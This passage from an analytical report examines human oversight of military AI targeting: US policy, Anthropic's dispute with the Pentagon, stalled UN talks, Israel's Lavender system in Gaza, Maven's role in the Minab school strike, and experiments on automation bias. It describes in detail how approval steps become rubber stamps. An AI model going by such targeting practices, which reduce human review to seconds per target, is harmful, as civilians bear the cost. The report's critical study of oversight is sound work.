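In this report's terms, this would be a move from approval to veto. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize any particular weapon. Under the doctrine, forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

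When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". An official gave NOTUS a similar assurance and attributed it to Directive 3000.09. The assurance may well describe current practice accurately, but the directive does not guarantee it. It also leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical.

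Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to use these weapons. It should reach initial operational capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, openly disputed who sets the limits. Anthropic supplied its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks. One issue was whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

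According to the Bloomberg report, Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons". It also held that humans should make the final decision to use force. The reliability argument could weaken as models improve, and testing could in principle settle it, but the argument for human decision would still apply to a model that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Requiring a human to make the final decision is also stricter than Directive 3000.09, under which the Pentagon can approve an autonomous weapon after review.

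The government holds that the military chain of command, not a supplier, should decide how troops use a lawful tool. NSPM-11 later made this general policy, without naming Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant temporary exceptions. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI.

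The government is right to worry about dependence, because a headquarters that plans operations with a tool would be in serious trouble if the supplier withdrew it halfway through. But this does not answer Anthropic's concern about reliability. A commander can accept responsibility for a weapon without knowing how often it misidentifies people, and the company that trained the model may know more about its weaknesses than the commander does.

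Even so, a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because the memorandum orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors, and the Pentagon could turn to one with fewer objections. A limit in public law would apply to every vendor.

### The UN talks

An international rule could have provided such a limit. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. By December 2025, a group of government experts had a provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which characterized these weapons much as the US directive does. To ensure that the weapons comply with the law, the draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

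The phrase combines the American word "judgment" with the campaigners' word "control", and "context appropriate" allows governments to disagree about both. Turkey told the United Nations that it interprets the references to control and judgement as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

The details therefore mattered more than the phrase. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) supported a draft that listed specific measures for human judgement and control, and required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the experts' final report, adopted on 5 September, still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But after Russia and the United States insisted on changes,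 the report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. The provision closest to an approval point called for humans to review targets identified by AI before a strike, but American and Russian diplomats removed it, according to the Xinhua report.

Most governments wanted to go further. In October, the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The convention's review conference in November could have started negotiations, but a single state can block a decision there. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3.30 a.m.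 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts are to report back in 2028, and the agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, since any binding protocol will still need the consent of Russia and the United States. States that want stricter rules sooner could negotiate a separate treaty, but the main military powers would probably not join.

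The United Kingdom also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico and are cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this can mean live supervision or limits set in advance. Britain could therefore relax its practice considerably without changing the policy, by deciding that a given context requires less involvement. Those who favour more autonomy can argue that jamming and fast attacks leave no time for live supervision. Opponents can argue that a limit which shifts with military pressure offers the least protection when commanders are rushed.

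### Agents that plan and recommend

All these rules are defined in terms of weapons, which leaves a gap for AI agents that plan operations or recommend targets but don't fire weapons themselves. Directive 3000.09 covers software that points out and ranks targets as part of a weapon system. If the same software runs at a headquarters and sends its list to a staff officer, the exclusion for systems that are not weapons would probably apply. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fit, and autonomy may increasingly lie in the network that connects weapons rather than in any single weapon.

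Suppose an agent reads intelligence reports and proposes 100 targets. An officer approves the list, and aircraft attack with guided bombs. The bombs pose no problem under the directive because a human selected every target. But one of the reports behind the list may be out of date, as reportedly happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The directive does not specify what the officer must know about the agent's sources or how long the review should take.

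An agent can also cause harm without recommending a target. If it sends a surveillance drone to another sector, the officer who approves the next strike may not see a family entering the building. The directive excludes unarmed drones, so its rules would not normally apply to the decision to move the drone.

Other rules fill part of the gap. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and adequately understand how a system works. Officers who plan attacks have the same legal duty to verify targets whether a person or an AI drafted the list. But these obligations are general, and the Pentagon is already introducing what its chief AI officer calls an "interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders.

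As NOTUS described it in the summer of 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's standard from weapons to planning agents, but it would also keep the standard's main weakness. The bill does not explain what that judgment consists of, so an officer who spent 36 seconds on each target could still claim to have exercised it.

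## Approving targets at speed in Gaza and Iran

In two recent bombing campaigns, officers approved targets that software had helped to find. Israel used several such programs in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and the United States used one called Maven against Iran from 28 February 2026. Both militaries say humans made the decisions, and no good evidence contradicts them. But Israeli officers who took part say the rules commanders set in advance mattered far more than the check on each name. In Iran, US forces bombed a school that their main intelligence database still listed as a military facility, roughly a decade after a wall was built between the school and the base next door.

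### What six officers said about Lavender

Most of what outsiders know about the Israeli program Lavender comes from six intelligence officers who worked with AI targeting during the war and spoke anonymously to a journalist. Abraham (2024) published their accounts in *‘Lavender’*, which appeared in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers described a program for marking suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. According to a summary in Fortune (2024), it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. Someone must have set the cut-off score, and a lower one would presumably have produced a longer list with more mistakes.

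Outsiders do not know exactly which characteristics counted. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch studied Israeli military publications in 2024 and found methods that could link people to an armed group based on whom they knew, which chat groups they belonged to, or how often they switched phones or moved house. People fleeing bombing also move often and borrow phones, so these signs can indicate displacement as easily as militancy.

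In the first weeks of the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to find out why the program had marked someone or look at the intelligence behind the choice. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with only a loose connection to Hamas, or none. The officers knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, which on a list of 37,000 would be 3,700 people. That error rate comes from an internal assessment that no outsider has audited.

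The 20-second checks seem to reflect how little scrutiny the army required at least as much as how little time there was. According to testimony quoted in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, the officer handled "dozens" of targets a day and saw no value in the work "apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, 48 checks would take 16 minutes, whereas an eight-hour shift would allow ten minutes for each. However, the officer may have had other duties, and was describing one stage in a longer process.

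### The rules set before the strikes

The officers also described limits on civilian deaths that applied to whole classes of target. Two of them said that early in the war, the army permitted attacks that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. For a top Hamas commander, it reportedly authorized strikes that could kill more than 100 civilians.

Other general decisions added to the danger. The army usually attacked people at home at night, with their families present, because they were easier to find there. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked them so that the army could bomb the house once they had entered. Three officers told Abraham that the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save more expensive ones. As a result, it would not attack a junior operative in a high-rise, because that would have required a precise bomb, but if he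 lived in a building with only a few floors, it could kill everyone inside.

Whoever set the allowance for civilian deaths had more influence over the outcome than the officer with 20 seconds to check each name. Suppose the army attacks 1,000 people whom Lavender has marked as junior operatives, and allows 15 civilian deaths in each strike. The rules then permit up to 15,000 civilian deaths, and about 100 of the targets are not operatives. A perfect identity check would cancel those 100 strikes and lower the ceiling to 13,500. Reducing the allowance to five would lower it to 5,000, even with no improvement in checking. These figures are ceilings, not estimates of how many people died.

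The allowance also set no limit on total deaths. At fifteen deaths for each of 37,000 names, the army could have killed 555,000 people, about a quarter of Gaza's population, without any single strike breaking the rule. Nobody alleges that the army planned this.

Officers formally approved each action, but in practice the arrangement was closer to approval within wide limits. Military Times reported that Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, described the general problem at a congressional hearing in September 2026. He said that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine operates within a framework that humans defined.

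### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes the military's statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". In June 2024, the military described Lavender as a database for organizing and cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not alone make someone a lawful target. According to statements in the AI Incident Database, the military's rules require analysts to examine each identification independently, and the military "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

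The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The military mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks. A rule can require an independent examination without setting a minimum time, so a hurried officer could treat a 20-second look as one. The accounts do contradict each other on whether Lavender identified suspects or only organized information about them, and outsiders cannot settle that without access to the software or its logs. Fortune could not verify the claims because the sources were anonymous. Testimony from six insiders is still substantial evidence, though, and details such as the civilian allowance are specific enough that documents could disprove them.

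The pace of the bombing is better established because the figures come largely from the military. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that an AI-assisted system had raised target production in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* cautions that these are rates of nominating targets, not of bombing them. Kochavi was describing the Gospel, which points analysts to objects such as buildings, whereas Lavender deals with people.

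Israel's top leaders pressed for more targets, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then head of the army, told the cabinet that aircraft had already hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, after 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

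Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The cabinet exchange gives some reason to doubt that, since Netanyahu reportedly went on to say "I don't care about targets" and told the army to bring down buildings. His government might have ordered heavy bombing even without a list of targets. The same article argues more convincingly that AI gave the bombing "the appearance of thousands of discrete, legally defensible decisions". An army that approves its targets one at a time can bomb only as fast as it finds them, and the software removed that constraint while leaving the approval step in place.

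### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is software that US commanders use to view and direct military operations. In Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer explains that it grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts who were spending 16-hour days watching drone video. The US company Palantir makes the current system, which has more than 50,000 users and combines over 150 data inputs, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals.

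Maven is a decision-support system that classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In the Iran campaign, it contained Anthropic's model Claude, which reportedly ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) cites The Washington Post's finding that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations. Senior US officials have confirmed part of this, saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

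The drafted justifications could make an approver too confident in a target. If a system proposes a target and then explains why it is lawful, both texts rest on the same data, so a military lawyer who reads them still has only one source. Similarly, the Patriot crews' matching reports may all have come from the same radar interference.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month. The monthly figure averages about 430 a day, almost the same as in the first 35 days in Gaza. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

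Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region had fallen "from weeks to hours". The two figures presumably describe different steps, but Stanley did not identify them in the statement. Neither figure measures how long a human looked at each target.

### How much time review takes

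The number of strikes cannot prove that nobody reviewed the targets properly, although critics often infer this from such a pace. The total review work is the number of targets multiplied by the time spent on each, and a headquarters can divide that work among many people. Feldstein may still be right, as he told O'Connor, that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small".

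| Time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish within a day, on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 6 minutes | 100 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |

A large headquarters could probably find 42 reviewers. It may also have much more than a day for the reviews, because staff can check fixed targets such as bases in the weeks before a war. At the later pace of 430 targets a day, half-hour reviews would take 215 hours of work a day, or 18 people on 12-hour shifts.

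Adding staff does not increase the time available for each target if one person has to review them all. A commander who personally approves 1,000 targets needs 100 hours at six minutes each. If only ten hours are available, each target gets 36 seconds. The same limit applies to a legal adviser or an imagery specialist who has no colleagues to share the work. Moltke's warning about commanders who take on too many tasks therefore still applies at the top of the chain of command, even when more staff solve the problem at lower levels.

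To judge whether the review was real, an outsider would need to know how many people worked at each step, how many minutes they spent and how many targets they rejected. The number of rejections is especially useful. If a system is wrong about one target in ten and reviewers reject one in 1,000, they are missing nearly all the errors, however long they look. No public account of the Iran campaign appears to give these figures.

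More time helps only if the reviewer spends it on the right information. An officer could learn more from two minutes with a recent satellite image than from half an hour with a database entry.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168.

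Anyone with commercial satellite images could have seen that the school building no longer belonged to a military base. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and had once been inside the compound. A wall separating the two appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's satellite analysis. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media.

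What happened inside the US military is less certain. The best account comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation and spoke to Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carries. In their version:

1. Analysts had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years earlier, and nobody corrected the entry in the main intelligence database.
2. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in another system, which had no connection to that database.
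3. In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalize targets. Central Command put the Revolutionary Guard's naval force high on its list.
4. The site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day.
5. Staff completed much of the work on target lists in several minutes, where it had once taken hours. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it is not clear why.
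6. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

The intelligence was therefore about a decade out of date, far longer than the few hours or days that people usually worry about in a fast-moving war. Press reports summarized by O'Connor also mention "ignored warnings". According to the officials, the 2019 warning may never have reached the people who approved the strike, which would make the strike a failure of record-keeping more than of judgement.

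In a non-binding report in September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not met its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

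### Who approved the strike, and what the Pentagon has released

No public account names the person who approved the attack. A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, so there may have been several chances to refuse. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Cooper has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

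They are very likely right that a human was in the loop, though Petraeus was giving an opinion and the other two were describing a general policy. But human approval does not explain much. If the approver saw an entry for a Revolutionary Guard facility, that person had the wrong information and thought they were agreeing to bomb a naval base, not a school.

The Pentagon has released very little. Some of its staff knew within hours that the US was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The full investigation began in March, and Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report of delays. President Trump said that month that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School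 Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) recounts an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, although the report had been nearly finished for months. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, and the US has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but that users of such tools often understand them differently from what the contract says. This plausibly explains why some staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence.

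It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's Claude ranked the school site or drafted a justification for attacking it. EconoTimes notes that the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, which leaves AI's role in the strike unresolved.

### Did AI cause the error?

Former military officials told the news outlet Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data in Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, reached a similar conclusion in Military Times, though he has no inside knowledge of the strike. He thought the military had almost certainly fired at coordinates it was given, and that the main problem was how close the school stood to the base. Bloomberg's sources, however, count heavy reliance on Maven among the causes.

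Changing one factor at a time helps compare these explanations. If the database had listed the site as a school, it would have given Maven no basis for recommending it, and the strike would almost certainly not have happened. If Central Command had used no AI, its staff would still have found a supposed Revolutionary Guard facility beside a real naval base. Because the campaign gave such bases priority, they might well have added it to the target list by hand. But they would probably have produced fewer targets for the first day, and someone might have had time to look for a recent image.

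The third factor is the staff whose job is to prevent civilian harm. The Biden administration built up this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The Pentagon adopted an action plan in 2022 and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires it to operate. Specialists mapped the civilian surroundings of each target, estimated who might be present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was not mandatory, but it had become routine.

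Hegseth dismantled most of these units. Headcount across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times.

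Staff cuts and officials' decision not to involve the specialists in planning both kept them away from Minab. Bloomberg's sources do not know whether a review would have raised questions about the site. It seems more likely than not that it would have, because the walls and the playground were visible from space and these teams check a target's surroundings. But one person could hardly have covered 1,000 targets. Even a team of ten, working 12-hour days, would have needed more than four days to spend half an hour on each target.

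Outdated data is the best-supported cause of the attack on the school, and the loss of the civilian-harm team removed the safeguard most likely to have caught the error. AI probably contributed by speeding up the process and by creating misplaced confidence that the software would detect what people had missed. The New Indian Express correctly notes that the reporting does not show that AI independently decided to attack a school.

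Some criticism of Maven also does not address the error at Minab, which came from a label in a database. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that the system correctly identifies objects about 60 per cent of the time, a serious weakness when searching images for vehicles. Better image recognition would have helped at Minab only if somebody had used it to check the site.

The US military made comparable mistakes before it had such software. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He argued that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies what military staff already do. On this view, what matters is that someone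 checks the results afterwards, whether a person or software made the decision.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that AI can help with the problem as well as make it worse, and that the Pentagon could have had such a check before the war. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

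### Approval without understanding: the September hearing

In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard five witnesses on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists Abraham's article on Lavender among the documents entered into the record.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that when the steps from finding a target to attacking it happen very quickly, it is hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

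The commission opened with an example from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, when Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The example shows what a human can notice, but it is less relevant to air campaigns, because missile crews don't see the faces of the people they are about to hit, with or without AI. For those crews, the equivalent check is a recent image or a call to someone who knows the area.

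Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted lawmakers to pay less attention to how autonomous a system is and more to whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs, and the reason may be hard to reconstruct. This would matter for a program like Lavender that scores people. At Minab, however, the decisive error was an ordinary database entry, which investigators could trace.

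Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon is verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The question matters because smaller errors attract much less attention than Minab, which the public learned of through the deaths of more than a hundred children. If US forces had identified 99.9 per cent of their 13,000 targets correctly, 13 strikes would still have hit the wrong target. Feldstein wants the military to collect information on accuracy in reviews after each operation. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which current law does not specifically require.

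The witnesses offered arguments and proposals more than new data, and some of their proposals would need more precise wording to prevent another strike like the one in Minab. So would the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill that three members of the House introduced in July. It would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But the military's own database, a non-AI source, listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against it could have approved the strike in good conscience.

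## Experiments on how people use machine advice

No public account of the campaigns in Gaza and Iran shows how often the people approving targets caught a machine's mistake. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. The results so far conflict. Young civilians often gave up correct answers when a machine disagreed with them, while cadets at West Point seldom did. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on information from a machine than on information from a human. The studies measured different things, which partly explains why their results differ. Hardly any of them used a language model.

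### When following the advice is a mistake

The opposite of automation bias is "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject sound machine advice, which can also lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

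A person who changes an answer after hearing from a machine has not necessarily made either mistake. Suppose someone who can tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones 72 per cent of the time gets a contrary answer from a machine whose errors are independent of theirs. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, the person's first answer is correct in only 22 per cent of such disagreements, so they should switch. If the machine is guessing at random, the first answer is still correct 72 per cent of the time, so they should keep it. In general, switching makes sense when the machine is more accurate than the person. Approvers therefore need a realistic idea of both error rates, which most of these experiments did not give participants.

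### Giving up a right answer

The largest experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Horowitz also worked on the Pentagon's update of Directive 3000.09.) Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it was said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training" or to be still in testing.

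Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The estimate for those with the most background is based on few people, as only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The rates also include changes from wrong answers to right ones. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, so accepting advice from a well-tested system may have been sensible.

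Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they focused on the easier rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice. In these rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, age and sex, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of these rounds and the young civilians in 18.2 per cent.

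Even these figures understate the influence of the advice, because they appear to include rounds where the participant was already wrong and the AI agreed. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians 52 per cent. If they did equally well in the easier timed rounds, the cadets gave up about 11 per cent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the civilians about 35 per cent.

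*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Its 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot, present in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had described itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the participant's.

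When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent before the advice and fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. These figures imply that they changed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones.

| Participants | Right before the advice | What they could check | Right answers given up when the machine disagreed (estimates) |
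|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 77% in practice | A visible aircraft | 11% |
| Young civilians | 52% in practice | A visible aircraft | 35% |
| Participants in the robot experiment | 72% | Only their own memory | 53% |

The comparison suggests that people resist wrong advice better when they are good at the task and can look at the evidence again. In the robot experiment, people who kept their answer had also been more confident at first, with an average rating of 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who gave in. Giving in did not make people any surer, so many accepted the robot's view on a simulated killing while still in doubt. An officer who approves a target from a database entry is in a similar position to these participants, unless someone can supply a recent image.

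Kahn and colleagues think military training probably contributed to the cadets' better performance, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also came from nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. But in this experiment the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, and the description alone influenced the cadets.

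The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion was more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because cadets seem to have been counted as "rejecting" advice when they kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed. With five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with advice. The paper counts 516, so it must have included nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet was already right.

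### Approving a strike on a machine's information

The best evidence of under-trust comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. For the experiments, researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding features that explained the system's output reduced the aversion.

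An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes what is probably the same research. Its author, who worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes that participants approved a strike more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and the author complains that people often assert it in military targeting without evidence.

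This preference for human sources seriously challenges the common fear that soldiers approve whatever the computer proposes. The participants served in the same military whose officers described 20-second checks in Gaza. But the preference does not show that people trust machines too little. They may trust human officers too much, or both too much. Willingness to approve also differs from the ability to distinguish good targets from bad ones. Someone who rejects more of the machine's proposals, whether right or wrong, will spare some wrongly identified people but also reject correct identifications.

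The experiments in Israel and the testimony from Gaza may both be accurate, because an army can overrule the caution of its members. Officers said they had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and someone who privately doubted the program would still have been expected to use it. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to the organization, rather than to bias in the individual operator, when standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

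Senior US officers also have reservations about AI, according to a survey experiment that Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran in October 2023 and reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). Lushenko asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in an AI technology used in a large war. Each officer saw nine descriptions that randomly combined features such as the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilian casualties. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate the effect of each one separately.

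Officers' trust averaged 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 when a human and the system shared control, and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Manual operation also scored lower than shared control, so more human involvement did not always raise trust. Trust reached 0.70 for the most precise systems, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." It fell to 0.47 when civilian casualties were highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation.

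The survey helps show which features officers care about, but it did not ask them to find an error. The descriptions also included the number of casualties, which nobody knows for certain when approving a strike. Lushenko (2023) had earlier warned that US officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced technologies they do not trust.

### Information that the machine lacks

In the aircraft experiments, a careful participant could find the mistake by looking at the picture. To find the error behind the strike on the school in Minab, however, the approver needed information that was missing from the recommendation. An older experiment on missiles more closely resembles that situation.

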